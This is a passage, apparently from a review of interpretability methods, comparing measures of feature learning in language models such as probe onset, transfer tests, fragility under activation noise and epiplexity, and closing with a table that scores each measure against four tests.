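| Moral words | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning in context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Grammatical word order and form | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

Reblitz-Richardson points out that the onsets follow the order of how well words alone predict each property. Words alone exceed the 70% threshold for the first two properties, so these two onsets may reflect when the model's word vectors became easy to separate rather than when the model learned anything about morality or sentiment.

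A transfer test is more convincing. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types of context-dependent pair and tested them on a fourth, which shared almost none of the decisive words. Probe accuracy was 55% at the start of the model's training and about 82% from step 9,000 onwards. On the same kind of test, a word-count classifier reached 60%, compared with 85% for probes on the fully trained model.

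Even a well-measured onset shows only when a feature appears, not how much of the training went into learning it. The model learns many other things in the same 5,000 steps, and a feature may appear late because it builds on others or because it rarely helps predict the training text. Onset can also fail to show when the computation develops. In Lepori and colleagues' arithmetic model, linear probes could read a² thousands of epochs before the circuit for it was complete.

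Probe accuracy often stops rising early in training, so Reblitz-Richardson also measured *fragility*, the amount of random noise in the activations needed to push a probe's accuracy below 60%. For moral words, accuracy levelled off at about step 4,000, while the tolerated noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 over the next 32,000 steps. Most of this drop came from changes in the scale of the activations. After correction for scale, the tolerated noise was nearly constant, at 13.8 and 15.0.

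Some differences remained after the correction. Fine-tuning on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" left probe accuracy within a point of fine-tuning on stories, but lowered the scale-corrected noise tolerance from 1.75 to 1.37. The confidence interval for the difference barely excludes zero. Fragility reflects how widely and redundantly a representation separates two classes. It is therefore closer to the share of variance than to training effort, and a copied feature can be very robust.

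Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called *epiplexity*, which comes closer to measuring how much a model learns. They look for the model that gives the shortest total description of a dataset within a fixed computing budget. Epiplexity is the length of that model's description, and the remaining bits are randomness that an observer with this budget can't predict. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity for such an observer, although a short program produces it. In Conway's Game of Life, an observer that can't simulate every step may benefit from learning how recurring shapes move, which takes more information to describe than the rules of the game.

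Epiplexity thus describes data as a bounded observer sees them, not a feature inside a particular model. One could apply it to a feature's labels, given the input. It would then measure how much a learner with the observer's budget has to learn to predict the labels, whether or not a given network had learned any of it. Finzi and colleagues stress that the measure doesn't indicate whether the learned structure is relevant to a specific task.

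### The measures against the four tests

No study of these measures applied all four tests, so the table's verdicts are inferences from the published methods and results and from the two-bit example. Circuit probing comes closest to passing all four, but most of the evidence for it comes from small arithmetic models, and it provides no common scale. A dash means that the test requires a named feature and the measure has none.

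| Measure | What it describes | Zero for copies | Zero for random by-products | Credits the function computed | Comparable across targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the full input | Named feature | Yes | No | No | Partly, as a share of headroom |
| Gain from layer to layer | Named feature | Only within a position | No | No | Location only |
| Circuit probing | Named feature | Only within a position | Yes, in one small model | Yes, in small models | No |
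| Share of variance | Named feature | No | No | No | No, because of biases |
| Feature-targeted learning coefficient | Named feature | Yes, if copying needs no weights | No | No | In principle |
| Hidden-state prediction | Total for an input | No | Untested | – | – |
| Computation density | Total for an input | No | Untested | – | – |
| Depth score | Total for an input | No | Untested | – | – |
| Probe onset | Named feature during training | Not reliably | Yes, if readable at step 0 | No | No |
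| Fragility | Named feature during training | No | No | No | No |
| Epiplexity | Data, for a bounded observer | – | – | – | – |
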